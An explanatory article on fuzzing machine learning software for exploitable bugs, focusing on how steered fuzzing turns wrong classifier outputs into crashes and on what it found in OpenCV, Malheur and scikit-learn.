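# Fuzzing machine learning software for exploitable bugs: steered fuzzing, what it finds, and how the bugs are reported

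## How fuzzing works and where machine learning software can fail

Fuzzing tests software by automatically running a program on very large numbers of generated or altered inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed random characters to other programs. The paper's definition requires at least some of the inputs to lie outside the range that the program's developers expected. Developers mostly test the inputs they expect, so the remaining bugs tend to be triggered by inputs they didn't consider.

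Machine learning systems have plenty of code to fuzz, because a trained model needs other software to run it. To classify a photograph, a program has to open the image file, decode it into numbers, load the model from disk and carry out a long series of multiplications. Much of that code is written in C or C++, where a memory error can let whoever supplied the file take control of the machine.

### The fuzzing loop

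American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) is a convenient example, since its design is simple and its documentation is frank about the details. Zalewski (2014), in *(kind of) new tool*, announced it with several image-parsing vulnerabilities already among its finds. He stopped work on it at the end of 2017, and since 2019 other developers have continued it as AFL++. The loop in AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* runs roughly as follows:

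1. The user supplies one or more seeds (valid starting inputs, such as a small photograph), and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes the next file from the queue and trims it, deleting pieces for as long as the program's measured behaviour stays the same.
3. It makes altered copies. It may flip bits, add or subtract small integers, overwrite a field with a value that often causes trouble (zero, say, or the largest integer that fits), delete or duplicate blocks, or splice two files together.
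4. It runs the program on each copy and records which code ran and whether the program crashed or hung.
5. It adds any copy that reached new code to the queue, as a starting point for further alterations. Crashing and hanging inputs go into folders of their own, and the fuzzer discards the rest.
6. It returns to step 2.

Step 5 makes this coverage-guided fuzzing. Coverage is the record of which parts of a program a run reached. To collect it, a modified compiler inserts a few instructions at each branch, and AFL records every jump from one branch point to the next. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks but make different jumps, so AFL counts the second as new. AFL also keeps a coarse count of how often each jump happens, so it treats a block running twice instead of once as new, but not a loop running 48 times instead of 47.

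AFL++'s *Technical Details* reports how much this helped on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files. The seed, a dummy text file, exercised 163 distinct jumps. Blind alteration reached 265 over a comparable number of runs, and AFL reached 2,597. The tool's own developer ran the test on a single program, so the tenfold gap may not carry over to others.

Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) illustrates the mechanism. Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and a program that decodes JPEG images. The decoder rejected the file. One early alteration happened to set the first byte to the value that begins every JPEG. The decoder rejected this version too, but it ran slightly different code first, so AFL kept the altered file. AFL then made further changes to that file and soon produced the correct second byte. After about six hours on an eight-core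 machine, AFL had built a valid image, blank and three pixels wide.

This works because the decoder checks the header in small steps. If a program compares a long string in a single step, a partly correct guess runs no new code, so the fuzzer can't build on it. This is why good seeds matter for most file formats. The problem is worse inside a model. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that almost all images follow the same path through an image classifier, because every image goes through the same layers of calculation. Coverage therefore doesn't show which inputs came closer to causing an error such as a division by zero.

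Speed is the other practical constraint. The AFL++ manual says most fuzzing jobs take days or weeks. It recommends more than 500 runs a second and says a job below 100 will probably take very long. A program that loads a large model before each answer will run far below the recommended speed, so testers have a strong incentive to fuzz smaller pieces of it.

### Harness, oracle and sanitizer

Testing a smaller piece usually means calling a library function directly. To do this, someone has to write a harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. As Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, the harness converts the fuzzer's bytes into the kind of data the function takes, calls the function, and checks the result.

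Deep learning libraries are awkward to fuzz because their functions take tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays of numbers with a shape and a data type. Random bytes lack this structure, so the harness has to build a tensor from them. Qin and colleagues' harness for a PyTorch remainder function supports 12 data types, so it divides the first byte by 12 and uses the remainder to choose one. A byte of 19 leaves 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The second byte, 10, leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the tensor has two dimensions. The next eight bytes give their lengths, 3 and 4, and the harness fills the tensor with 12 numbers of 4 bytes each. If the fuzzer changes the first byte from 19 to 20, the type becomes an 8-bit integer and the same tensor takes 12 bytes of data instead of 48. Changing one byte can therefore change how the harness reads the bytes that follow, but the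 function still receives a properly formed tensor.

For its third job, the harness needs an oracle, the rule by which a test decides that the program has failed. Early fuzzers counted only crashes as failures. This rule needs no extra checks, since the operating system already reports crashes, but it misses a lot. For example, a program that writes a few bytes past the end of an array often keeps running. A sanitizer, which is instrumentation that reports illegal memory access or undefined behaviour as it happens, catches much of what the crash rule misses. Clang's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual for a widely used sanitizer, gives the typical slowdown as a factor of two.

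The choice of oracle strongly affects which bugs a fuzzer detects. In *GPU-Fuzz*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) fuzzed the GPU code of PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle and found 13 new bugs. Five of them corrupted memory without producing an error, and the researchers detected these only because they ran every test under NVIDIA's sanitizer for GPU code.

A sanitizer doesn't report a wrong result when every memory access is legal. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, mentions another kind of oracle called differential testing, which runs two implementations on the same input and compares the results. A wrong result with no crash or error message is a silent failure. In *Summoning Demons* (2017), Stevens, Hong and colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced steered fuzzing to find silent failures by forcing a crash whenever the result is wrong.

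### The layers of a machine learning application

Xiao and colleagues divide a deep learning application into three layers: the application, the framework and the libraries underneath. Separating the operators from the rest of the framework helps because the two receive different data.

| Layer | What it does | What an outsider may control |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Takes requests, prepares inputs, acts on the answers | Requests, settings, the path to a model |
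| Framework (PyTorch, TensorFlow) | Builds, loads and runs models | Model files and add-ons to them |
| Operators | Do the arithmetic on tensors | Numbers and shapes that follow from an input or a model file |
| Third-party libraries (OpenCV, libarchive) | Decode images, sound and archives | The raw bytes of a file |

The bottom row is the most exposed to attack. A photograph a stranger uploads reaches the image decoder before any model runs, and the decoder has to interpret every length and offset the stranger wrote into the file. Stevens and colleagues treat this stage, where raw inputs become numbers, as the only point of contact with the outside world, so every external attack has to start there.

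That was already a little narrow in 2017, when Xiao and colleagues listed training data and models from other people as further routes of attack. The second route has grown a great deal since. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models into more than 5,000 code repositories, whose developers frequently used them without verifying a hash or checking where they came from. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for further training of language models. A user could name an adapter (a small file of extra weights for an existing model) in a web form, and the tool passed that file to PyTorch's loading function without a secure-loading check. Since the saved format can carry instructions as well as numbers, a malicious adapter could run code on the server. The remedy is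 a loader that accepts only plain data.

Outsiders reach the operators less directly. An operator is one library function on tensors, together with its low-level code for the CPU or GPU. Convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over an image, is the standard example. A grid $k$ cells high, with a distance $d$ from each cell to the next, spans $e = d(k-1) + 1$ rows of the image. In the rule that Li and colleagues took from the operator's documentation, the number of rows in the output is then

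$$1 + \frac{h + 2p - e}{s}$$

for an image of $h$ rows with $p$ rows of padding at the top and bottom, over which the grid moves $s$ rows at a time. An image 128 pixels high, with a padding of 1, a grid of 5 and both $d$ and $s$ at 1, gives 126. The GPU code relies on numbers like these to work out which addresses to write to and how to share the work among threads. Li and colleagues found that mistakes in sharing out the work, or in the boundary checks, were a common root cause in all three frameworks. Someone who sends photographs to a service that first shrinks them all to one size has little influence over such numbers. Someone who supplies the model file may be able to choose most of them.

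A device that reads only its own built-in camera is even less exposed, but Xiao and colleagues say an attacker may still tamper with the sensor or, if the camera sends its pictures to a server, work out the protocol and send malformed data directly to the server.

### Faults and the harm they do

Five kinds of fault account for most of what fuzzing finds in this software. The first two concern memory and the rest arithmetic.

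- An out-of-bounds write, in MITRE's *CWE-787 Out-of-bounds Write*, puts data past the end or before the beginning of the intended buffer (the block of memory set aside for it), and an out-of-bounds read takes data from there.
- Use after free, also in the catalogue of software weaknesses that MITRE maintains, means that a program goes on using a block of memory after releasing it, when the block may already hold something else.
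- Integer overflow happens when a result is too large for the bits that store it, and typically wraps round to a small or negative number.
- Not-a-number (NaN) is the value that floating-point arithmetic gives for an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero, and nearly every calculation that takes in a NaN returns another.
- Loss of precision happens when a program converts a number to a format that holds fewer digits.

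Arithmetic faults often cause memory faults. If the calculation of an output's size overflows, the program may reserve too small a buffer and then write past its end. Li and colleagues traced three of the bugs they found to integer overflow, but in two of them a check on the CPU stopped the program before the GPU code started.

Denial of service is the most common harm and the easiest to notice. The program crashes, loops forever or runs out of memory. Arithmetic errors can also cause it. Training reduces a cost function, which measures how wrong the model still is, and Stevens and colleagues point out that if the cost is NaN (not a number) for every example, training may never reach its stopping condition. Developers run into milder versions without any attacker. *Securing the AI Supply Chain (2025)* includes reports of GPU memory filling up while a model is answering, as well as of use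 after free and buffer overflows.

Programmers call that gradual filling a memory leak. In security, leaked memory is a different harm, where an out-of-bounds read returns the contents of neighbouring memory, which might be another user's data. Code execution is the most serious harm because the attacker's instructions run on the machine with whatever access the program had. Attackers usually achieve it through an out-of-bounds write that replaces an address the program will later jump to. Li and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that GPUs do not separate writable memory from memory that holds instructions, so an out-of-bounds write on a GPU could change the code itself.

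Wrong outputs are the harm specific to machine learning. For example, a malicious file may escape detection, or corrupted training data may skew a model for everyone who uses it. Stevens and colleagues consider such errors hard to detect because people run the systems as black boxes and an attack usually has no symptom besides the wrong output.

Fuzzing does not find every kind of vulnerability in machine learning software. Dong and colleagues collected 251 public vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure disclosed since January 2024. The patterns that recurred most strongly across projects were resource exhaustion in serving interfaces (16 cases), bypassed access controls (13), servers that fetch an address the attacker chose (11) and unsafe loading of models (9). A fuzzer that watches for crashes and hangs has a fair chance of finding resource exhaustion. It would probably miss bypassed access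 controls, because the program returns a normal reply to the wrong person.

Public reports of such bugs use three abbreviations. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. A CNA, or CVE Numbering Authority, is an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers. CVSS is a standard score for a vulnerability's severity, from 0 to 10.

### Two subjects with similar names

Researchers also use machine learning to ease bottlenecks in fuzzing, such as generating inputs that reach new code. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (Saavedra, Rodhouse and colleagues, 2019) surveys this work, in which the program under test can be anything, such as a PDF reader. This work can overlap with the fuzzing of machine learning software. Qin and colleagues, for example, had a language model write the harnesses they used to fuzz libraries that run models.

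Adversarial examples are easier to confuse with software bugs, because the symptom can be identical. An adversarial example is an input with a small deliberate change that makes a correctly implemented model give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the change can be too slight for a person to see. The weakness is in what the model learned, so patching the image decoder will not help. Stevens and colleagues, by contrast, hid a face from a detector by exploiting a fault in how the software rendered the picture. Their attack did not depend on the learned model, so retraining would not have stopped it. A memory bug can also alter data that other people supplied, which an adversarial example cannot do.

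Running the same weights on the same picture with a different decoder and framework can often show whether a wrong answer comes from the model or the software. The model is the more likely cause if the error persists, and the software is if it disappears. Rounding differs slightly between implementations and can change the answer in borderline cases, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of a software bug.

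## How steered fuzzing turns a wrong answer into a crash

When an altered photograph makes a face detector miss a face, the program outputs "no face" and exits normally, so AFL reports nothing. Steered fuzzing adds a few lines of code that crash the program whenever this happens, and AFL then finds the wrong answer as it would any other crash. Stevens and colleagues gave a talk on the method at a 2016 workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, and call it guided fuzzing in one version of their paper. They describe it as semi-automated, since a person decides where to add the lines and which answer counts as wrong, and the fuzzer does the searching.

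### Mapping the program

The tester first needs to know where in the program a wrong result could arise. Stevens and colleagues start from a structure that many learning programs share. Feature extraction turns raw files into a table of numbers, the feature matrix. During training, the program makes predictions with the current model, and a minimisation algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the cost function. The program repeats this until the model is accurate enough, then stores the model and uses it to label new inputs. Clustering programs instead group unlabelled inputs by how similar their features are.

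| Component | Faults to look for | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Missing or weak checks on the input | Poisoning, evasion, misclustering, code execution, denial of service |
| Prediction | Any arithmetic fault | Evasion, poisoning |
| Cost function | Any arithmetic fault | Denial of service, poisoning |
| Minimisation algorithm | Any arithmetic fault | Denial of service, poisoning |
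| Model representation | Loss of precision only | Evasion, poisoning |
| Clustering | Any arithmetic fault | Misclustering |

Poisoning corrupts training and produces a faulty model. In evasion, the model stays intact but gives a particular input the wrong label. The arithmetic faults are overflow, NaN, loss of precision and underflow, where a result too close to zero for the number format typically becomes zero. Prediction code is prone to NaN because it often computes logarithms and square roots, which are undefined for negative numbers. Model representation has its own row because models are usually trained and used at different times. The program has to save the model and load it again, and converting it along the way can lose digits.

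The table lists where a fault can start, but the damage often appears somewhere else. A component can pass bad output to the next one or overwrite the next one's memory directly. If a decoder leaves half of a photograph blank, the fault is in feature extraction, but the first sign may be an empty list from the face detector. A single check at the end of the program can therefore catch faults from several components, though it won't show which one failed. Checks further upstream narrow the cause, but each catches fewer faults.

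### Choosing the seed and the failure

The seed needs a known outcome. For OpenCV, a computer vision library, Stevens and colleagues used a photograph in which the program found a face. AFL's manual recommends keeping seeds below 1 kB if possible, because most changes to a large file miss the fields that control how the program reads the rest. It also helps if the model classifies the seed by a wide margin, since a tiny change to a borderline picture can change the answer even when there is no bug.

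The tester should run the unaltered seed many times before starting. Some programs use random numbers, or add numbers in a different order from run to run, and if the same file sometimes gets a different answer, the check will give false alarms. AFL displays a "stability" percentage, but this measures whether the same input runs the same code each time, so the answer could still vary at 100%.

Next the tester picks a decision point, a place in the program whose outcome determines the result. For a face detector, this can be the list of faces it returns. Stevens and colleagues advise matching the failure condition to the effect the tester is looking for. To look for evasion in the face detector, the tester uses an empty list as the condition. For a classifier with many classes, the condition could be that the top class differs from the seed's or, more narrowly, that the classifier identifies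 a stranger's photograph as a particular employee. To look for loss of precision, the tester compares a number before and after a conversion, and the condition is met if the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance.

### Two alterations to the program

A run can end with a real crash, the original answer or a changed answer. To make AFL report only the changed answers, the tester makes one alteration that hides real crashes and another that forces a crash when the answer is wrong.

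Real crashes get in the way because damaged files cause so many of them. Stevens and colleagues found a "disturbingly large number" of images that crashed OpenCV while it was parsing them. An illegal memory access usually makes the operating system send the program a signal called a segmentation fault, which kills it. A program can register a handler, a function that runs when the signal arrives. Stevens and colleagues put such a handler around the parsing code and had it simply exit the program. They then turned crashes back on and added the check at the decision point. In pseudocode:

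```
on segmentation fault:            # hides real crashes
    exit normally

image = decode(file)
if decoding failed:
    exit normally
remove the handler

faces = detect_faces(image)
if faces is empty:                # forces a crash
    crash
```

AFL needs no change because it treats any run that ends in a fatal signal as a crash, whatever the reason. Stevens and colleagues caused the signal by using an invalid memory address, but calling the standard function `abort()` works too. AFL's manual recommends this for ordinary software, for example when decoding the same image several times gives different results, or when compressing and then decompressing a file doesn't return the original. The manual also suggests a compiler setting that keeps such checks out of the released program, which would otherwise crash on every photograph without a face.

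The two lines that exit if decoding failed are needed because some decoders return an empty image when they reject a file. The detector finds no face in an empty image, so without these lines every rejected file would count as a finding.

AFL's default settings make AddressSanitizer abort the program when it detects an error. An abort raises a different signal from a segmentation fault, so a handler for segmentation faults alone would not catch it. The tester can handle both signals during parsing or run the steered session without a sanitizer.

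The handler also hides bugs worth fixing, so an ordinary fuzzing session should come first. Stevens and colleagues followed this order and based the steered search on the crashes and rendering faults from their earlier work. The handler doesn't catch memory errors that raise no signal. The program continues with corrupted data, and if this changes the answer, the check detects the change.

### A toy classifier from seed to finding

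Suppose a program labels tiny greyscale pictures "day" if their average brightness is at least 100 and "night" otherwise. Each file contains the width, the height and then the pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 254. A filler byte, 255, may appear between rows, and decoders should skip it. The program's decoder starts with an all-black picture and fills in the rows, but a bug makes it stop and report success when it reaches a filler byte.

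The seed is a 4-by-4 picture in which every pixel is 150. The average is 150 and the answer is "day", so the tester sets the failure condition to "night" and starts AFL.

1. AFL changes the height to a huge number, and the decoder runs off the end of its buffer. The handler exits the program, so AFL doesn't record a crash.
2. AFL darkens one pixel. The average falls slightly and the answer stays the same. The program ran the same code as before, so AFL discards the file.
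3. AFL inserts a byte with the value 255 after the first row. The decoder reads four pixels and stops. The average is now $4 \times 150 / 16 = 37.5$, the answer is "night", and the check crashes the program. AFL saves the file in its crash folder.
4. The tester compares the saved file with the one AFL made it from and sees that they differ by one byte. Another image viewer shows an evenly grey picture. The format allows the byte, so the decoder is at fault.

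The fix is to skip filler bytes and return an error whenever the picture is incomplete. The saved file then becomes a regression test.

AFL helps with step 4 by leaving crashing files untrimmed, which makes them easier to compare with the originals. AFL++'s stated rule counts a crash as new if the run made a jump that no earlier crash made, or missed one that all earlier crashes made. Files that take different routes through the decoder can therefore appear as separate findings, whereas a tool that grouped crashes by location would put them all together, because every forced crash happens on the same line of code.

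Fuzzing a real program takes much longer than this example suggests. Stevens and colleagues needed 10.1 million alterations of one photograph to get a wrong answer from OpenCV. At an assumed 200 runs a second, that takes about 14 hours. Eight copies of AFL on eight cores could finish in under two hours if they divided the work perfectly. A program that runs only once a second would need 117 days.

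Loading the model may take up much of a slow run. AFL avoids some of this by starting the program once, pausing it and copying the paused process for each run. The tester can move the pause to after the model has loaded. According to AFL++, moving it past slow start-up work makes some programs more than ten times faster. Moving the pause doesn't speed up the prediction itself, so large models remain slow.

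### Why a changed answer is ambiguous

The central weakness of steered fuzzing is that the check fires on any changed answer. The change may come from a software bug, but the alteration may also have damaged the picture so badly that the new answer is correct, or the model may have made an ordinary mistake. In the toy program, all three look the same to AFL:

| Alteration | Average from this decoder | Average from a correct decoder | Why the answer is "night" |
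|---|---|---|---|
| Filler byte after the first row | 37.5 | 150 | The decoder has a bug |
| Last 12 pixels set to 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | The picture really is dark |
| Six pixels in one corner set to 0 | 93.75 | 93.75 | The model mistakes a dark object in a bright scene for night |

In the first two rows, the classifier receives the same 16 numbers. The two cases differ only in their files, so no check placed after the decoder can tell them apart.

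Ordinary software has less trouble with inputs that make no sense, because it often rejects them. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a square root function, which should raise an error for a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any tensor of the right shape, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car will still name an animal.

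Test generators alter images until a classifier changes its answer, but the new answer is worthless as a test if the image no longer shows the original subject. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) gives some idea of how often this happens. Researchers used generative image models to alter the images and had two people judge each result. One set-up changed the answer for all 87 of its handwritten digits. The reviewers agreed that 35 of the altered pictures still showed a digit, but only 12 of those showed the original digit. Another set-up changed the answer for 85 pictures of teddy bears, of which 71 were valid and 23 still showed a teddy bear. The results were far better for pizza, with 63 of 73 pictures still showing pizza.

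These shares don't apply to AFL, which alters a file's bytes without any model of what pictures look like. Changing a comment field leaves the picture intact, while one wrong bit in compressed image data can garble everything after it. Still, the shares suggest that a tester who counts every forced crash as a bug could be wrong most of the time.

Shrinking the files can make the problem worse. AFL's afl-tmin tool simplifies a crashing file and keeps each change if the program still crashes. It begins by overwriting large blocks with the character "0", which has the value 48. A picture full of 48s is dark, so the toy check would still fire, and the tool would probably overwrite the filler byte that exposed the bug.

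### Separating bugs from damaged pictures

Differential testing with a second decoder solves most of this for decoder bugs. The program crashes only if the picture from the decoder under test gets a changed answer while the picture from a reference decoder still gets the seed's answer:

```
a = classify(decoder_under_test(file))
b = classify(reference_decoder(file))
if a != seed_answer and b == seed_answer:
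    crash
```

In the toy program, only the filler byte now causes a crash. In the other two cases the decoders produce matching pictures, so the check passes. afl-tmin also becomes safe to use, because a uniformly dark picture no longer causes a crash. Stevens and colleagues did something similar by hand when they opened their altered photograph in other image programs and saw that the face was still there. The method can miss bugs in the prediction code, because both pictures go through that code and may get the same wrong answer. Finding such a bug takes a second implementation of the prediction step.

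Correct decoders can also produce slightly different pixel values from the same JPEG file. *SysNoise* (2023) found such differences between OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, three common packages, partly because some use a faster, less exact version of one calculation. According to *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), a difference in a single pixel value could change a network's prediction. The check therefore needs a tolerance. For instance, it could fire only if the two pictures differ by more than rounding can explain.

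Decoders differ more seriously on unusual files, and fuzzers produce a lot of those. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) tried 12 decoders on 276 JPEGs from WhatsApp that contained an empty table. Eleven decoded all of them and one decoded none. On a valid JPEG with four colour components, only three of the 12 returned the ordinary three-channel picture that the test required. Neither result necessarily means a decoder has a bug, since it may not support the feature. When only one decoder accepts a file, the tester's simplest choice is to log it separately.

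Another remedy is to limit how much the fuzzer may change. It could leave the pixel data alone and alter only headers and other fields, or the program could exit early if the reference decoder shows that the picture differs too much from the seed. Measuring the change in the picture is safer than counting changed bytes, because changing one byte of compressed data can alter much of the picture. Test generators also limit their changes, but Riccio and Tonella found that small changes don't always preserve the correct label. Tight limits also prevent the search from reaching bugs that only show up far from the seed.

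A person still has to review what remains. Riccio and Tonella tested whether software could do part of this review. They had 220 people judge pictures from five test generators and compared their verdicts with those of two automated validators, which flag pictures unlike the training data. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time and did worse on complex images. That may be good enough to decide which pictures to review first, but not which findings to report.

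### Source code, placement and distance from a wrong answer

Stevens and colleagues assume access to the program's source code, but how much of it the tester needs depends on the decision point. A face detector returns its list to the program that called it, so the tester can put the check in the calling program without changing the library. Checks on the cost function or on a conversion inside the library require the library's source. AFL can collect coverage from a program without source by running it in an emulator, but this is slower.

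A person still has to choose where to put each check and define what counts as a failure, so the method finds wrong answers only at the points someone thought to check.

The weak coverage signal that Xiao and colleagues found in image classifiers also affects steered fuzzing. In the toy program, a picture with five black pixels has an average of 103, and a sixth would change the answer, but AFL discards the picture because the program runs the same code on it as on the seed. In that sense, the name "steered fuzzing" is an overstatement, because the check labels an input only once the answer has changed and doesn't guide AFL before that. This matters less for decoder bugs, because a rare branch in the decoder does count as new code.

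AFL++ can help with difficult comparisons by splitting them into smaller steps or copying the compared values into the input file. Copying works best when the program compares unmodified input, which machine learning programs rarely do. No byte in the toy file holds the average brightness, so copying 100 into the file achieves little.

### Directed and assertion-based fuzzing

Directed fuzzing tries to reach a chosen place in the code, such as a recent patch. *BullsEye* (2026) explains how AFLGo, the first practical tool of this kind, measures progress. For each block of code, AFLGo works out the smallest number of steps to the target, and an input's score is the average over the blocks it ran. An input that passes through five blocks at distances 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 scores

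$$\frac{4+3+2+1+0}{5} = 2.$$

AFLGo then spends more time altering the inputs with low scores. In the toy program, targeting the line that forces the crash would help very little, because every picture that decodes normally runs the same blocks up to the final comparison. A picture with an average of 149 therefore gets the same score as one with an average of 101. Directed fuzzing could instead help the tester reach a rare branch of the decoder.

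Later work on directed fuzzing found related problems in ordinary software. *AFLGopher* (2025) points out that realistic inputs may never take a given short path through the code. *HF-DGF* (2025) adds that a good directed fuzzer must also explore the different states the program can be in at the target. Exploring those states is nearly all of the difficulty in steered fuzzing.

One way to steer the fuzzer is to report a number to it as well as coverage. IJON is a set of annotations that does this, and *AIJon* (2026) uses a language model to insert them into a program automatically. In the toy program, an annotation could report the difference between the two decoders' pictures. This would be a better choice than average brightness, because damage to the picture affects both decoders alike. If the annotation reported brightness, the fuzzer would keep darker and darker pictures and end up with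 ones that really are dark.

*Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct method for arithmetic faults. The researchers collected 61 functions that can give badly wrong results for certain inputs. For each function, they trained a small model, called a soft assertion, that takes the function's inputs and outputs "increase", "decrease" or "no change". "No change" means that the current inputs should already trigger the fault. The fuzzer passes this output backwards through the program's calculations to work out how to change the original input, much as training passes errors back through a network.

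One example from Sharmin and colleagues is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers) point in the same direction. It divides by the length of each vector, and PyTorch replaces any length below $10^{-8}$ with $10^{-8}$ to avoid dividing by zero. For one very short vector, this gave 0.840 instead of 0.910, and the program that used the result computed a loss of 0.160 instead of 0.090. The error caused neither a NaN nor a crash. They detected it by comparing PyTorch's result with that of a more stable NumPy version, so their oracle avoids the ambiguity of relying on a changed answer.

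The tool found all the known bugs in 79 benchmark programs and 13 new ones in 15 real applications, though developers had confirmed only one of the 13. In one case, a numerical fault made a model that reads brain scans wrongly answer "no tumor". Unlike a steered check at the end of the program, the approach requires knowing in advance which functions are unstable.

Soft assertions build on ordinary assertions, which programmers commonly use to state conditions that must hold whenever the program reaches a given point. A violation normally stops the program. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) describes how developers place assertions at critical points, for example after a compiler has optimised some code, to confirm that the result is still correct. A fuzzer can search for violations without further preparation. Steered fuzzing uses the same mechanism with a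 weaker condition. An ordinary assertion such as "the two channel counts are equal" should hold for every input, while a soft assertion such as "the picture shows a face" holds only for the seed and for copies that still show the face.

True assertions are hard to write, however, and when an assertion is wrong, it is again unclear whether a failure is a bug. In *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), a language model audited software and wrote an assertion wherever it judged the code to be safe. A fuzzer then tried to break the assertions. Each violation meant either a real defect or a mistaken assumption, and the system had to determine which before reporting a bug or correcting the assertion. In a colour-management library, for example, the model assumed that an earlier check guaranteed equal channel counts, but a wildcard setting bypassed that check. The program read past the end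 of a buffer only later, in a different part of the code, so the fuzzer could break the assertion more easily than it could trigger the crash. The system found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. This suggests that steered fuzzing can now avoid some of the work of placing assertions by hand, at least for memory bugs, where a later crash can confirm that a violation matters.

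### Steered fuzzing in Python

Most people write machine learning programs in Python, but Stevens and colleagues could not use AFL on Python code, so they read the source of scikit-learn, a Python library, by hand. They wrote that no fuzzing tool for Python was available, which wasn't quite accurate, since piwheels dates the first release of *python-afl*, an AFL add-on for Python, to April 2015. Its developer describes it as an experimental module for pure Python code, so it would have measured nothing inside the compiled code that does most of the arithmetic.

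Google (2020) closed much of this gap with Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer that grew out of an internal event in October 2019. At first it handled only native extensions, the compiled parts of Python libraries, and Google later added coverage for Python code itself. Trail of Bits' *Atheris*, a short guide from a security firm, recommends it for both. As Google's *Atheris* explains, the tool reports a failure whenever the code raises an exception that nothing catches. A steered check therefore takes only a few lines:

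```
def test_one_input(data):
    try:
        image = decode(data)
    except DecodeError:
        return                         # hides parsing errors
    if classify(image) != SEED_ANSWER:
        raise RuntimeError("answer changed")
```

Catching the decoder's exception replaces the signal handler only for errors that Python can catch. A segmentation fault in compiled code still kills the process. Atheris calls the test function repeatedly in one process, so the fault ends the whole session, as would a handler that exits. A tester who expects many such crashes has to fix them first or run the decoder in a separate process. To get useful coverage inside compiled libraries, the tester must also rebuild them with instrumentation.

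Atheris also lets the tester supply a custom function for altering inputs, which makes it easier to keep pictures intact. In Google's example, a program decompresses its input before checking it. Random changes almost always make compressed data invalid, and Atheris had made no progress after more than two million runs. With a custom function that decompresses the data, alters it and compresses it again, Atheris found the planted error within seconds. A similar function could open an image file, change only its header fields and save it again, so that more of the changed answers would be caused by the software rather than by changes to the picture.

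## What steered fuzzing found in OpenCV, Malheur and scikit-learn

Stevens and colleagues tried their method on OpenCV and on Malheur, a tool that groups reports of how suspicious programs behaved so that an analyst can see which programs belong to the same malware family. Malheur unpacks archives of these reports with the library libarchive. The researchers also read the source code of scikit-learn. They count seven bugs in all.

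| Software | Component | Fault | Effect | How found | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Image reading | Memory corruption that leads to a double free | Crash, possibly code execution | Plain fuzzing | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | Image reading | Memory corruption from corrupt chunks in a file | Crash | Plain fuzzing | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | Image rendering | Draws only part of some JPEGs | Detector misses a face | Plain fuzzing, then steered fuzzing | None |
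| libarchive | Unpacking archives | Memory corruption | Code execution | Plain fuzzing | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur | Feature extraction | Faulty bounds check before a write | Other people's files can change cluster | Plain fuzzing, then steered fuzzing | None |
| Malheur | Feature extraction | Rounds numbers to a shorter format | No harm found | Probably reading code, then steered fuzzing | None |
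| scikit-learn | Model representation | Loses digits of very large numbers | Wrong predictions | Reading code | None |

The paper doesn't name the method for every bug, so the "how found" entries for libarchive and Malheur are inferred from the order in which it reports the work. If that inference is right, steered fuzzing discovered few or none of the seven faults. It was used to check whether a known fault could change an answer, and it found a way in two of three cases.

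The two OpenCV memory bugs take effect when the program frees the matrix that holds an image. By then, a malformed file has overwritten fields in the matrix's record, so the program tries to free memory at the wrong addresses. In a double free, the program frees the same block of memory twice. This can corrupt the list of free blocks, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control of the program. The paper marks CVE-2016-1516 as exploited and lists code execution as the impact, but its argument is that attackers have achieved this with similar bugs in other image software. The evidence for crashes is much stronger, because the fuzzing produced 3,197 images that crash OpenCV.

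### Hiding a face from the detector

The face-detection experiment began with a single head-and-shoulders portrait. Stevens and colleagues added their check for an empty list of faces to a sample program that comes with OpenCV. After 10.1 million alterations, AFL produced a file that OpenCV rendered incorrectly and in which the detector found no face. Google Photos showed the face clearly when it opened the same file. The method produced such pictures in all five trials.

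This is good evidence that a rendering fault can cause a wrong answer and that an unmodified fuzzer can find a file that triggers one. Five successes in five trials are weaker evidence that the search is reliable. A search that fails 45% of the time would still succeed in all five independent trials about one time in twenty ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). The paper also describes only one seed, so the trials are little evidence of how the search would do on other photographs.

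The most important missing control is differential testing with a second decoder. A person can see the face in Google Photos, but the paper doesn't report whether the same detector finds it in a correct rendering of the file. The detector probably would, because the partly drawn picture is an obvious reason for it to have missed the face.

It would also help anyone repeating the work to know how many files set off the forced crash because AFL had really ruined the portrait, since that number determines how much a person has to review. A comparison with blind alteration of the same portrait would help too. Stevens and colleagues already knew about the rendering fault when they started, and without a comparison the 10.1 million alterations could be a good result or a poor one.

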